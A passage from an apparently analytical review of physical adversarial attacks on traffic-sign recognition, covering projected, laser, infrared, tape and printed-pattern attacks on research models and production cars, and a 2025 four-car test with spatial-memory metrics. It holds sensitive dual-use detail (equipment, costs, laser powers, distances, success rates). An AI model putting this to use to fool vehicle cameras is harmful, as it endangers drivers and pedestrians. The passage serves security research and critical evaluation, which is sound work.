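| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

LISA-CNN was again the easiest to attack. Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN, was the most robust. It sometimes recognized the sign from its octagonal outline alone, which a pattern on the sign's face does not change.

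Transfer attacks also depended on dim light. Patterns computed on YOLO v3 kept Google's Vision service from detecting the sign in every frame the team submitted at 120 lux, but in only 24% of those at 600 lux.

The team then reused the patterns they had computed for the lecture theatre while driving toward a stop sign on a private road shortly before sunset. Both classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. An attacker could therefore prepare patterns for several light levels in advance.

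### A mirror and a flashlight

Hsiao and colleagues used a circle of light, which a flashlight or a round mirror can produce. The attacker chooses three numbers, two for the circle's centre and one for its radius. To find the circle that gives the correct label the highest loss, the attacker runs zeroth-order optimization on the classifier's confidence scores, and about 120 queries are enough. Surfaces reflect the same light differently, so the team trained a network on pairs of photographs, with and without the light, to simulate its effect on a given sign.

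With 120 queries, the simulated light fooled two classifiers on 61 to 65% of German daytime images and 93 to 94% of night images. For the American signs, the rates were 73 to 82% by day and 87 to 99% by night. The team suspects that the larger day-night gap for the German signs comes from a lack of night images in the training data.

For the physical test, the team used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto four working signs on its campus, and lit the same signs with a flashlight at night. The classifier misread all four signs in both conditions. This is weaker evidence than the projector tests because the team does not report distances, light levels or the share of video frames misread. The team also filmed each sign under the light for 20 seconds beforehand to adjust its simulation, and did not average over different views. The results show that a circle of light can cause a misreading, but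 not that the error would last as a car approaches.

They also point out that low sun, reflections from buildings or a car's own headlights might cause similar errors without any attacker. In 2026, MohajerAnsari and colleagues used this attack and Zhong's shadow attack to test newer classifiers.

### Infrared light that only the camera records

Camera sensors respond to some infrared light that people can't see. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it to keep colours accurate, but some car cameras have no filter so that they work better at night. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) aimed an infrared laser at a sign so that a camera without the filter would record a bright purple or orange spot on it.

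The attacker chooses the spot's horizontal position, vertical position and diameter, and the laser's power. Laser light reflected from a rough surface forms speckle, a grainy pattern that is hard to simulate, so the team photographed real spots of several sizes and strengths and subtracted the clean sign. They filled in the steps between these spots with a neural network designed for slow-motion video, then used a black-box search to look for the four values that gave the correct label the lowest average confidence. The attack is untargeted and requires confidence scores from the target model or a similar one.

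Indoors, at 3 metres and 100 lux, the optimized spots succeeded every time against all the models tested. Spots in random positions almost never worked on the stop sign, but they fooled the speed-limit models in 10 to 100% of trials. The laser shows up better on white than on red. The attack on the speed-limit sign kept working as the light increased to 300 lux, but the attack on the stop sign succeeded much less often above 230 lux.

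The attack was less predictable against object detectors. A spot optimized for a distance of 6 metres prevented YOLO v3 from detecting the stop sign at 6 metres, but not at 4, 5 or 7. A car passes through all of those distances within a second or two. The high success rates in the team's driving tests are for classifiers that received an image cropped to the sign.

### Targeted infrared attacks from a moving car

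A single round spot gives an attacker little control over which wrong label the sign receives. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, shone an infrared lamp through a transparent film printed with small squares. The squares block the light, so the camera sees a brightened sign with a pattern of patches at normal brightness. The team says the equipment costs less than $50.

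The attack assumes access to the classifier's probabilities. Its software starts with randomly placed squares, moves some of them, and keeps the change only if it brings the classifier's output closer to the target label. To make a pattern robust, the software averages the score over simulated views and queries the classifier up to 2,500 times.

The team then drove past real signs, starting 30 metres away, with an unfiltered camera behind the windscreen. They tested ten patterns for each kind of attack.

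| Intended effect | Frames at 10 km/h | Frames at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The first three rows list targeted attacks, but any failure to recognize the sign counted as a success in the driving tests with the projector and the laser. The camera was a Raspberry Pi module, and the team assumed the car had no infrared filter.

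Zimmer's pattern is fixed once the film is printed. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) presents a fast-spinning infrared display whose pattern an attacker can change and trigger.

### Daylight, distance and aim

The outdoor tests took place under quite different conditions.

| Attack | Light source to sign | Ambient light | Camera | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | the sun | sunlight, no lux figure | moved toward the sign | 100% of frames, one sign |
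| Projector | 2 m | 120 lux | car at 10–15 km/h | over 77% to 100% of frames |
| Mirror or flashlight | no figure | no figure | photographs | four of four signs |
| Infrared laser, night | 3 m | 120 lux | car at 5–13 km/h | 85–100% of frames |
| Infrared laser, day | 1.5 m | 982 lux | car at 5–13 km/h | 80–100% of frames |
| Infrared lamp | 2 m | about 1,000 lux | car at 10–30 km/h | 80–99% of frames |

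None of the attacks that used their own light source was tested above about 1,000 lux, roughly an eighteenth of the light on a sunny day. Lovisotto and colleagues consider their projector practical only below about 400 lux, as around sunrise or sunset or under dark clouds. For the daytime test, Sato's group halved the distance between the laser and the sign, and one of the stop-sign attacks needed 226 milliwatts, compared with 45 for another at night. They expect an attack in strong sunshine to need more than 500 milliwatts, which is in the most hazardous laser class, and did not try it for safety reasons. In Zimmer's simulations, attempts to make a German stop sign look like a speed limit sign succeeded 76% of the time at 10 lux and 69% at 2,000 lux, but no more than about 15% at 5,000 lux.

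Headlights matter much less. Zimmer's team found that dipped headlights had no significant effect. European rules limit how much light these headlights may throw upwards, to about 22 lux on a sign 2 metres high and 9 metres away. But Lovisotto's team expects full beams to weaken a projection.

Projecting from farther away requires a more expensive projector. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that a $3,200 model could deliver the necessary 800 lux from 7.5 metres and a $44,000 model from 13 metres. A laser beam spreads much less than a projector's light. Sato's group fooled a classifier with a laser 25 metres from a speed-limit sign at only 26 milliwatts, but the attack failed beyond that distance.

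All the attacks in the table light the sign, which is easier than aiming at a moving car because the attacker can line up the equipment once and leave it. Sato and colleagues describe an earlier infrared attack with a 30-watt lamp that had to stay pointed at the car's camera from 12 metres away. Even when the light is aimed at the sign, the car's movement changes the angle from which the camera sees the reflection. With one stop-sign classifier, moving the camera from 1 metre to 1.5 metres to the side of the laser cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero at distances of 3 to 6 metres.

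The infrared laser and infrared lamp attacks work only on cameras without an infrared filter, so Sato and colleagues recommend that manufacturers fit a filter or use another defence. They say that Tesla Model 3 cameras lack filters, but that manufacturers rarely disclose this detail, so nobody outside the industry knows how many cars are vulnerable. The teams in the table all attacked research models rather than the software in production cars, though other researchers have projected images of whole signs in front of production cars.

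## Early tests on single production cars

Between 2020 and 2022, three groups reported fooling commercial systems. One group stuck tape on a sign, another showed pictures of whole signs, and the third printed signs with a pattern computed using a substitute detector. They judged success only by what the system displayed or how the car drove.

### From four stickers to one strip of tape

The security company McAfee started by repeating the academic work. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by McAfee's Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi, describes how the team built its own classifier, connected it to a webcam, and designed stickers that made it classify a stop sign as "added lane". The team then switched to speed-limit signs, because cars of the time didn't yet brake for stop signs but some did use speed limits. The classifier still identified a speed-limit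 sign correctly when the researchers covered part of the sign or placed stickers at random, but specially designed stickers made it classify a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. One such attack also transferred to three general-purpose networks.

Researchers next tested two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X. Their cameras came from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, and used its EyeQ3 chip. The researchers had no access to the system's weights or scores, so they could only show the car a sign and see which speed limit appeared on the display.

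Four stickers almost immediately made the Model X show 85 instead of 35. The team then removed stickers to find out when the attack would stop working, but the car kept misreading the sign. In the end, they needed only a single strip of black electrical tape, about 2 inches (5 cm) long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

McAfee presents this as a test of whether attacks developed on an open model carry over to a closed one, but the result is weak evidence that they do. The webcam classifier misread the sign only when all four stickers were in particular places, whereas the car misread it with just one strip. A 3 with a longer middle bar looks more like an 8, so the camera may simply have confused two similar digits. To find out whether the computed positions mattered, the team would have had to test the Teslas with random stickers too, and it reports no such test.

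### What the Tesla did next

These Teslas had a function called Speed Assist, which read the speed limit, and a cruise control that could adopt that limit as its set speed. After the car misread the altered sign, it did not speed up until the driver engaged the cruise control by double-tapping a lever. It then began to accelerate toward 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there.

The published video stops at 50 mph, according to Stumpf's *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (2020). MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but that figure is the difference between the two speed limits, and McAfee did not measure it. Stumpf also points out that the cruise control still responded to vehicles ahead, so the tape could not have made the car drive into stopped traffic.

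McAfee says the cruise control engaged every time the car misread the sign. In its post, the company reports only "a high rate of reproducibility" for the misreading and refers to a separate test matrix for the number of runs.

Tesla fitted the Mobileye EyeQ3 camera from September 2014 to October 2016, and Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 cars were vulnerable. Audi, Mazda and Nissan also used the EyeQ3, but McAfee didn't test their cars. It tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera. The tape didn't fool that camera, though the researchers call the test very limited. Newer Teslas no longer had Mobileye cameras and, at the time, didn't appear to recognize traffic signs at all. Tesla said it would not fix the problem in the older hardware.

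Mobileye replied that the altered sign would fool a person as well, and that it didn't consider tricking the camera this way an attack. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, also quotes the company as saying that it had designed the system to assist a human driver, and that autonomous vehicles would check the camera's readings against crowdsourced maps and other data.

McAfee's evidence doesn't show whether people would misread the sign. Povolny and Trivedi write that many people who saw it didn't realize it had been altered, but McAfee doesn't report asking them what speed they read. The camera did worse than these people only if they read 35, since reading 85 would be the same mistake. Even so, a driver on an ordinary 35 mph road would probably find a limit of 85 implausible, and a car could use a map to make the same check. Povolny told Beene that people were unlikely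 to use the trick before cars became truly autonomous.

### Phantom signs

Ben Nassi's group at Ben-Gurion University used no perturbation. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) call a projected or displayed picture a "phantom" when a driver-assistance system treats it as a real object. A phantom stop sign is an ordinary picture of a stop sign. The software labels it correctly but mistakes it for a real road sign, which makes this an appearing attack. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or scores, or a substitute model.

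The group's most systematic tests used the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera and small display that owners can add to an existing car. It warns the driver but doesn't control the vehicle. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*, installed one in a Renault Captur and drove at about 25 km/h toward a screen showing a projected speed-limit sign. They varied one property at a time:

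- The device ignored signs less than 16 cm across and detected larger ones from about 5 to 16 metres away.
- It accepted every colour scheme they tried, including black and white.
- It rejected all seven wrong shapes, among them a triangle, a hexagon and a star.
- A sign projected for 100 milliseconds was enough, but shorter projections failed.
- With 20 drives for every hour of the day, the attack worked at all hours and best in the evening and at night.

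The researchers also projected 21 speed limits that real signs don't use. Their table shows that the device ignored 15 of them, although they conclude that it doesn't ignore incorrect speed limits. It displayed a limit for the other six, showing 69 as 60, for example, and 190 as 110.

For a more realistic demonstration, the researchers mounted the projector on a drone and projected a speed-limit sign while the car drove through a town. The device displayed 90 km/h where the limit was 30. They did this once, whereas the daylight test involved many drives.

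The group tested how briefly a phantom stop sign could appear and still be detected by a Tesla Model X, which could brake for stop signs. They projected the signs onto a screen 2 metres in front of the car for between one and 24 frames, at 24 frames a second. According to Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye device. In the group's videos, a phantom lasting ten frames, or 0.42 seconds, appeared 15 times.

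Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Tesla Model X’s Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement*, then hid a stop sign for half a second in a McDonald's advertisement. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road to simulate a hacked billboard. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the road. The project's website gives the sign's duration as 125 milliseconds, but that seems to be the figure for the Mobileye device.

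The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could have shown that there was no solid sign. The researchers suspect that Tesla chose to trust the camera when the sensors disagreed, reasoning that braking for nothing is safer than failing to brake.

A person would probably not have made these mistakes. Few drivers would obey a speed limit glowing on the side of a building. The group developed software to place the sign in the part of an advertisement where viewers were least likely to notice it, so a driver might not see the sign or know why the car had stopped.

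Mobileye again denied any flaw. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Signs from above*, the company said that its system had seen an image of a street sign and that this was good enough. That standard is defensible for a device that only warns the driver, but according to the same account, Mobileye also applied it to semi-autonomous cars, where a false sign could directly affect the driving. Tesla declined to comment because some of the experiments had used an "experimental" stop-sign function, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. The stop in front of the television is therefore weaker evidence of how Teslas behaved in ordinary use at the time.

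### Printed signs computed on YOLO v5

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, returned to computed patterns. They had no access to the target car's software, so they trained their own YOLO v5 detector on 50 types of Chinese traffic sign and used its weights to design altered 40 km/h signs.

The researchers used Expectation over Transformation, adding blur and low resolution to the usual changes of view to imitate a car's camera. The software pasted the sign into many street scenes at sizes from 1% to 50% of the picture. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLO v5 predicts 3 × (20² + 40² + 80²) = 25,200 boxes, most of them unrelated to the sign. At each step the optimizer therefore kept only boxes that overlapped the sign well: ten for the hiding attack, three for the untargeted attack and one for the targeted attack.

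The loss for the hiding attack is

(c / nk) · sum over the kept boxes of 1 / (1 − P) + ‖x − x′‖²

P is the probability that a box contains an object, n is the number of simulated views, and k is the number of boxes kept per view. The last term keeps the altered sign x′ close to the original x, and a larger c allows a more visible pattern. A box with P = 0.9 adds 10 to the sum and one with P = 0.1 adds 1.1, so boxes with high P influence the optimization most.

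For the untargeted attack, the detector should still find a sign but label it wrongly. Each box then contributes

1 / P + 1 / (1 − V)

where V is the confidence in the correct class. If P and V both start at 0.9, the contribution is 11.1. Lowering V to 0.1 reduces it to 2.2, whereas lowering P to 0.1 would raise it to 20. The optimizer is therefore rewarded for changing the label and penalized for hiding the sign. The targeted attack adds a reward for "speed limit 60". The appearing attack starts from a random pattern and tries to make the detector see "speed limit 5".

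Jia's team made the signs to the same specifications as real ones and filmed them with phones. The table shows the share of frames in which each attack succeeded. The YOLO v5 column comes from drives at 20 to 30 km/h, and the other columns come from transfer tests straight ahead of the sign, all within 30 metres.

| Attack | YOLO v5 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
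| Hiding | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Appearing | 60.5% | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Untargeted | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Targeted | 92.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |

The hiding attack transferred well, but the targeted attack failed almost completely on two of the four detectors. Jia and colleagues explain that erasing a sign's features is easier than imitating those of another sign. As with the edge patch, all the models shared one training dataset, so the success rates on a real car could be lower.

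Distance weakened the targeted attack even on YOLO v5. On a sunny day, with the sign 1.5 metres high, the attack worked in 54% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but only 3% at 25 to 30 metres. The driving rates also come from fewer trials than frames. The targeted attack's rate is based on 645 frames, which at 30 frames a second is about 21 seconds of film, or four to six approaches to the sign.

The car was an unnamed new 2021 model. Its TSR recognized only speed limits and displayed them after the car had passed the sign. It showed 40 for the clean sign, but not for the signs made for the hiding and untargeted attacks. The researchers don't say how many times they drove past each sign, and they don't report any targeted attack on the car or any effect on its driving. Both attacks had the same visible result, a missing 40, so the test can't show whether the car failed to detect the signs or misread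 them.

The penalty on large changes was meant to keep the signs looking normal, so a person should still have read them as 40. The researchers do not report testing this with drivers.

Jia's group believed it was the first to attack a production-grade detector in a real vehicle. Morgulis and colleagues had already reported in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial TSR system in real driving conditions. Jia's group describes that earlier target as a classifier, but outsiders can't easily tell which kind of model a car contains when its software is closed.

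### What one car can establish

McAfee's taped signs and Nassi's displayed phantom signs each fooled a production system, which is enough to disprove a claim that none can be fooled. Showing how often such attacks work, and on how many cars, requires more evidence.

How well a test establishes an attack's success rate depends on the number of drives. If an attack works on all n drives, a true success rate as low as 0.05^(1/n) would still produce that result one time in twenty. That lower limit is 5% for one drive, 37% for three and 86% for twenty. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who has only one chance to fool a particular car.

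As in the detector experiments, a test of a hiding attack needs a clean sign for comparison. If a car fails to display an ordinary speed-limit sign on one drive in ten, a single drive past a pattern that has no effect will look like a successful attack 10% of the time. Jia's team shows that the car could read the clean sign, but not how reliably.

More drives in the same car would not show whether either attack works on other models. McAfee's two Teslas had the same camera and chip, so they count as one system for this purpose. The attack failed on the 2020 vehicle, which had a different camera. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, told Beene that autonomous cars should have to pass a "vision test", which would at least check many models against the same signs. A later group tried Jia's printed signs on several models and could not reproduce the success on any of four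 other cars.

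## The four-car test of 2025

Ningfei Wang's group at the University of California, Irvine, tried Jia's attack and two older ones on four production cars and presented the results at a security conference in February 2025. Nearly all the attacks failed. The group thinks a major reason may be a design it discovered in three of the cars, which it calls spatial memorization. Once such a car detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past. This makes hiding a real sign harder but also makes planting a false one easier.

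### Six patterns in a rooftop car park

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They name five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but by agreement with the manufacturers they don't reveal which four they tested. Car 1 recognized stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognized speed limits, and Car 2 recognized both, so there were five functions to attack.

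The team tested only hiding attacks, because these disable the function altogether, and used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Every test was a transfer attack, since the cars' software is closed. The team chose the three published attacks that had already hidden a physical sign from a model other than the one used to compute the pattern:

- RP2, in the version that Eykholt and colleagues designed against the detector YOLO v2
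- SIB, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* by Zhao and colleagues
- FTE, the hiding attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* by Jia and colleagues

None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. On the models used in those papers, with full access to the weights, the rebuilt attacks were about as strong as the originals or stronger. RP2 had a success rate of 60.5% (63.5% for the original), FTE 98.7% (98.8%) and SIB 84.5% (60.5%).

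For the car tests, the team computed each of three attacks on two substitute detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. For the stop sign, it used ready-made versions trained on the COCO photographs. For the speed limit sign, it trained both detectors on ARTS, a dataset of American signs. This gave the team six patterns for each sign, which it tested on five functions, for 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, in 25,000 to 30,000 lux. The signs were put up only for the tests, so no map could contain them and the cars had to rely on their cameras. Each drive began about 50 metres from the sign, farther away than the car could detect a clean one. The team drove at 5 mph (8 km/h), the car park's speed limit, and made three drives for each combination, for a total of 90 drives past altered signs, plus 15 past clean ones.

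The researchers judged each drive by the car's display. Cars 2 to 4 showed a new speed limit only when they were halfway past the sign, where the limit starts to apply, so an attack on a speed-limit sign succeeded if the car didn't display the limit as it passed. A stop sign has to appear earlier, so an attack on one succeeded if the car didn't display the sign before passing it. Earlier papers mostly counted video frames instead of whole drives.

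### Two successes in thirty

The table shows the number of drives on which each attack hid the sign.

| Attack and substitute | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, limit | Car 3, limit | Car 4, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
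| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The attack failed on every drive in 28 of the 30 combinations. It succeeded on every drive in the other two, both involving Car 2's stop-sign function, for an overall success rate of 6.67%.

Ordinary misses can't plausibly explain those two successes. Car 2 displayed the stop sign on all three drives past a clean sign and on all 12 drives past the four patterns that failed. It displayed nothing on the six drives past the two patterns that worked.

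An attacker would have had trouble predicting which patterns would work. RP2 worked when the team computed it on Faster R-CNN and failed when they computed it on YOLO v5, while the reverse was true of SIB. Neither attack worked on the same car's speed-limit function. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the accuracy differently for each type of sign, but they can't check this because the software is closed. They reported the weakness to the company.

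FTE failed on all 30 drives, although it was the only one of the three attacks whose inventors had reported success on a production car. Jia's group confirmed to Wang's group that it had tried each attack on that car only once.

Wang and colleagues contrast their 6.67% with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The gap is real, but the two figures measure different things. The 51.6% is an average of three rates that all count video frames:

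- The 18.9% for RP2 is the outdoor rate of its stickers against Faster R-CNN.
- The 46.1% for SIB matches the average of eight outdoor rates in Zhao's paper, which range from 9% to 78%.
- The 89.8% for FTE matches the average over the four transfer targets in Jia's paper.

Wang's team also printed stop-sign versions of the rebuilt attacks and filmed them outdoors. The patterns hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average across six detectors that the attacks hadn't been designed for. RP2 reached 42.6%, better than in its original paper, and FTE reached 35.7%, far worse than in its own. Production cars therefore don't account for all of the drop from 51.6%.

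### Signs that a car remembers

To find out whether the cars remembered signs, the researchers parked each car facing a spot at the roadside and did the following:

1. They showed the car a sign at that spot for 1 or 3 seconds.
2. They hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds.
3. They drove past the empty spot and watched the display.

A car that stores the signs it detects will display a speed limit as it passes the sign's location, but will keep a stop icon on until it reaches the stop sign's location.

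In every trial, Cars 2, 3 and 4 remembered a sign after it was no longer visible, and Car 2 did so with both signs. Car 1 never did. The longest wait was 60 seconds, so the memory may last longer. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for no more than 3 seconds. The three cars seem to store a sign's type and position and delete them only when they reach that position.

Remembering a sign after a brief detection is sensible for ordinary driving, because a lorry may block the view of a speed-limit sign just before the car reaches it, and the limit still applies. It also undermines most hiding attacks, because the car stores the sign if the attack fails even briefly. In these tests, one second in view was enough. The same design helps an attacker who wants the car to report a false sign, since the pattern has to work only once.

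Earlier papers often divided the approach into distance ranges and called an attack effective if it did well in most of them. On a car with memory, a hiding attack has to do well in all of them. Suppose a pattern always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half. It averages 50% over the frames, but on every drive it will fail as a hiding attack and succeed as an appearing attack.

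### From frames to whole approaches

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures that anyone can calculate from ordinary video tests, without a production car. Let d be the distance over which the detector can normally see the sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time in which the car can memorize a sign. The car covers a distance of v·t in that time, so the approach contains

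m = d / (v·t)

memory segments, each long enough for the car to store the sign. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with d = 30 metres and t = 0.5 seconds, each segment is 6.7 metres long and m is about 4.5.

A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment of the approach. If the segments are independent and the attack's chance of success in segment j is rⱼ, its chance over all m segments is r₁ × r₂ × … × rₘ. An appearing attack has to succeed in only one segment, so its chance is 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₘ).

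With five segments and a success rate of 50% in each, the results are:

- hiding: 0.5⁵ = 0.031, or 3.1%
- appearing: 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969, or 96.9%

Counting frames would score both attacks at 50%. With only two segments, the hiding attack would succeed on 25% of approaches and the appearing attack on 75%.

In practice, researchers measure success over distance ranges of their own choosing, such as every 5 metres, which rarely match the memory segments. If there are n such ranges, each contains m/n memory segments on average. Wang and colleagues therefore raise each range's rate to that power:

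SysHA = r₁^(m/n) × r₂^(m/n) × … × rₙ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − r₁)^(m/n) × (1 − r₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − rₙ)^(m/n)

SysHA is the system-level success rate for a hiding attack and SysAA the one for an appearing attack.

The first formula simplifies to SysHA = Gᵐ, where G is the geometric mean of the n rates (their product raised to the power 1/n). A geometric mean drops sharply when one of its values is close to zero, so a hiding attack can have a low SysHA if the pattern fails at a single distance and works at all the others.

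Wang and colleagues also prove that for equal frame rates, SysAA is never lower than SysHA. Geometric means shorten the argument if the approach contains at least one memory segment. Let H be the geometric mean of the failure rates 1 − r, so SysAA = 1 − Hᵐ. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, and the average success and failure rates sum to 1, so H and G, the geometric mean of the success rates, sum to at most 1. Raising numbers between 0 and 1 to a power of 1 or more can't make them larger, so Gᵐ + Hᵐ is also at most 1. Hence Gᵐ, which is SysHA, is at most 1 − Hᵐ, which is SysAA.

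### The three attacks recalculated

The team printed the three hiding attacks on stop signs, filmed them outdoors, and tested each attack on the detector its inventors had used, with full access to the weights. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, followed by the system-level rate.

| Distance | RP2 on YOLO v2 | SIB on YOLO v3 | FTE on YOLO v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
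| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average over frames | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| SysHA | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but YOLO v2 still detects it in 90% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. FTE is weak at 15 to 20 metres. Their geometric means, 43% for RP2 and 30% for FTE, are therefore well below their ordinary averages. SIB's geometric mean of 85% is close to its average because it has no such weak range. This is also why SIB keeps about half its success rate while the other two lose almost all of theirs.

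Wang and colleagues conclude that it may not be appropriate to call these attacks effective at the system level, even when the attacker has the weights. That is convincing for RP2 and FTE, but SIB's 45.1% is still a serious failure rate for a stop sign. FTE's low score is also partly due to this particular test. Its average of 47.5% is about half the 98.7% that the rebuilt version reached when the team first checked it against Jia's paper, and neither figure includes the effect of memory.

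The system-level rates also depend heavily on t, which nobody has measured. The team never showed a sign for less than a second, so its memory test sets only an upper limit on t. The researchers averaged the published rates over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over 20 values of t between 0.05 and 1 second. With SIB's figures at 30 mph, the formula gives about 70% for a t of one second, 50% for half a second and 3% for a tenth of a second. The 45.1% is therefore an average over possible cars whose rates would differ widely depending on t.

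Zhao's group had designed an appearing attack as well, so Wang's team could compare the two kinds of attack from one source.

| SIB | Hiding, frames | Hiding, SysHA | Appearing, frames | Appearing, SysAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Transfer, average of six detectors | 38.9% | 12.4% | 31.7% | 64.2% |

Hiding is the stronger attack in both rows when success is measured by frames, but appearing attacks are stronger once memory is included. Memory also removes most of the benefit of Zhao's nested patterns. Adding them to an RP2 appearing attack raised its success from 67.6% to 82.8% of frames, but raised its system-level rate only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already succeeded at some point during nearly every approach.

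A statement by UC Irvine (2025) focuses more on the dangers of the attacks than on their failures. In it, Wang says memory makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected". In this study, the team based that claim on a calculation from research detectors and didn't try an appearing attack on any of the four cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later reported a 97% success rate for an appearing attack on two production cars.

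### What memory cannot explain

The results count against spatial memory as the main reason the hiding attacks failed, because it was neither necessary for resisting them nor enough to stop them. Car 1 has no spatial memory, yet it displayed the stop sign on all 18 drives past altered signs. The only car that any attack fooled was Car 2, which has memory. Two patterns fooled its stop-sign function, but its speed-limit function, which also has memory, resisted all six.

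The scoring rule may have helped Car 1. An attack on a stop sign failed if the car displayed the sign before passing it. If a brief display was enough, a single lapse would have made the attack fail even against a car that did not store the sign in memory, so the rule would have had much the same effect as memory.

A simpler explanation is that most of the patterns didn't transfer. A manufacturer's detector has different weights and training data from YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, and it may have detected the altered signs all along. The car would then display the sign with or without memory. For stop signs, an experimenter could partly separate the two explanations by noting when the icon appears. Car 2 shows a stop sign once it has detected it, so if the icon came on at the usual distance, the pattern had little effect. If it came on only in the last few metres, the pattern worked for most of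 the approach and then failed.

Wang and colleagues support the memory explanation with another comparison. When they applied SysHA to the transfer attacks on six research detectors, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, which they consider similar to the 6.67% on the cars. But the 12.6% assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph, and the cars drove at 5 mph. At that speed, a car takes more than 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres. If t is one second and a detector has exactly the average rates, the formula predicts about two successes in a million approaches. Two combinations worked on all six of their drives, which doesn't fit that prediction.

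The results fit better with large differences between systems. If a pattern hides the sign from one detector in every frame and from another in none, its average success rate is 50%, but it would succeed on every drive in one car and on none in the other. All 30 combinations gave all-or-nothing results.

### Slow cars and linked segments

The low speed may also have made the cars look more resistant than they would be on a road. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the slow car has about six times as long to detect and memorize the sign. If a pattern keeps the sign hidden in 95% of one-second segments, the product formula gives it a 32% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach at 5 mph and an 83% chance at 30 mph. Some of the patterns that failed on the roof might therefore work in traffic. The team chose the speed for safety. It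 puts hiding attacks in particular at a disadvantage, whereas it would help an appearing attack.

The product formula assumes that the segments are independent, so an attack that works in one segment is no more likely than usual to work in the next. Real segments are linked because the printed pattern, the light and the detector stay much the same throughout a drive. In an extreme case, a pattern might work in every segment on half of the drives and in none on the other half. Each of the five segments in the earlier example would still have a rate of 50%, but hiding and appearing would both succeed on 50% of drives, instead of 3.1% and 96.9%. The true figures for a car with memory probably lie between these extremes.

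Another simplification could make SysHA overstate an attack's success. The formula treats the share of frames in which the sign is hidden as the chance that it stays hidden for a whole segment. If a detector misses the sign in every other frame, the rate is 50%, but a car that needs only a few detections to store the sign would almost certainly store it. SysHA and SysAA are useful for comparing patterns, and they correctly give a lower score to a hiding attack that has a weak spot. They are less reliable for predicting how often a given car will miss a sign.

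### How much three drives can establish

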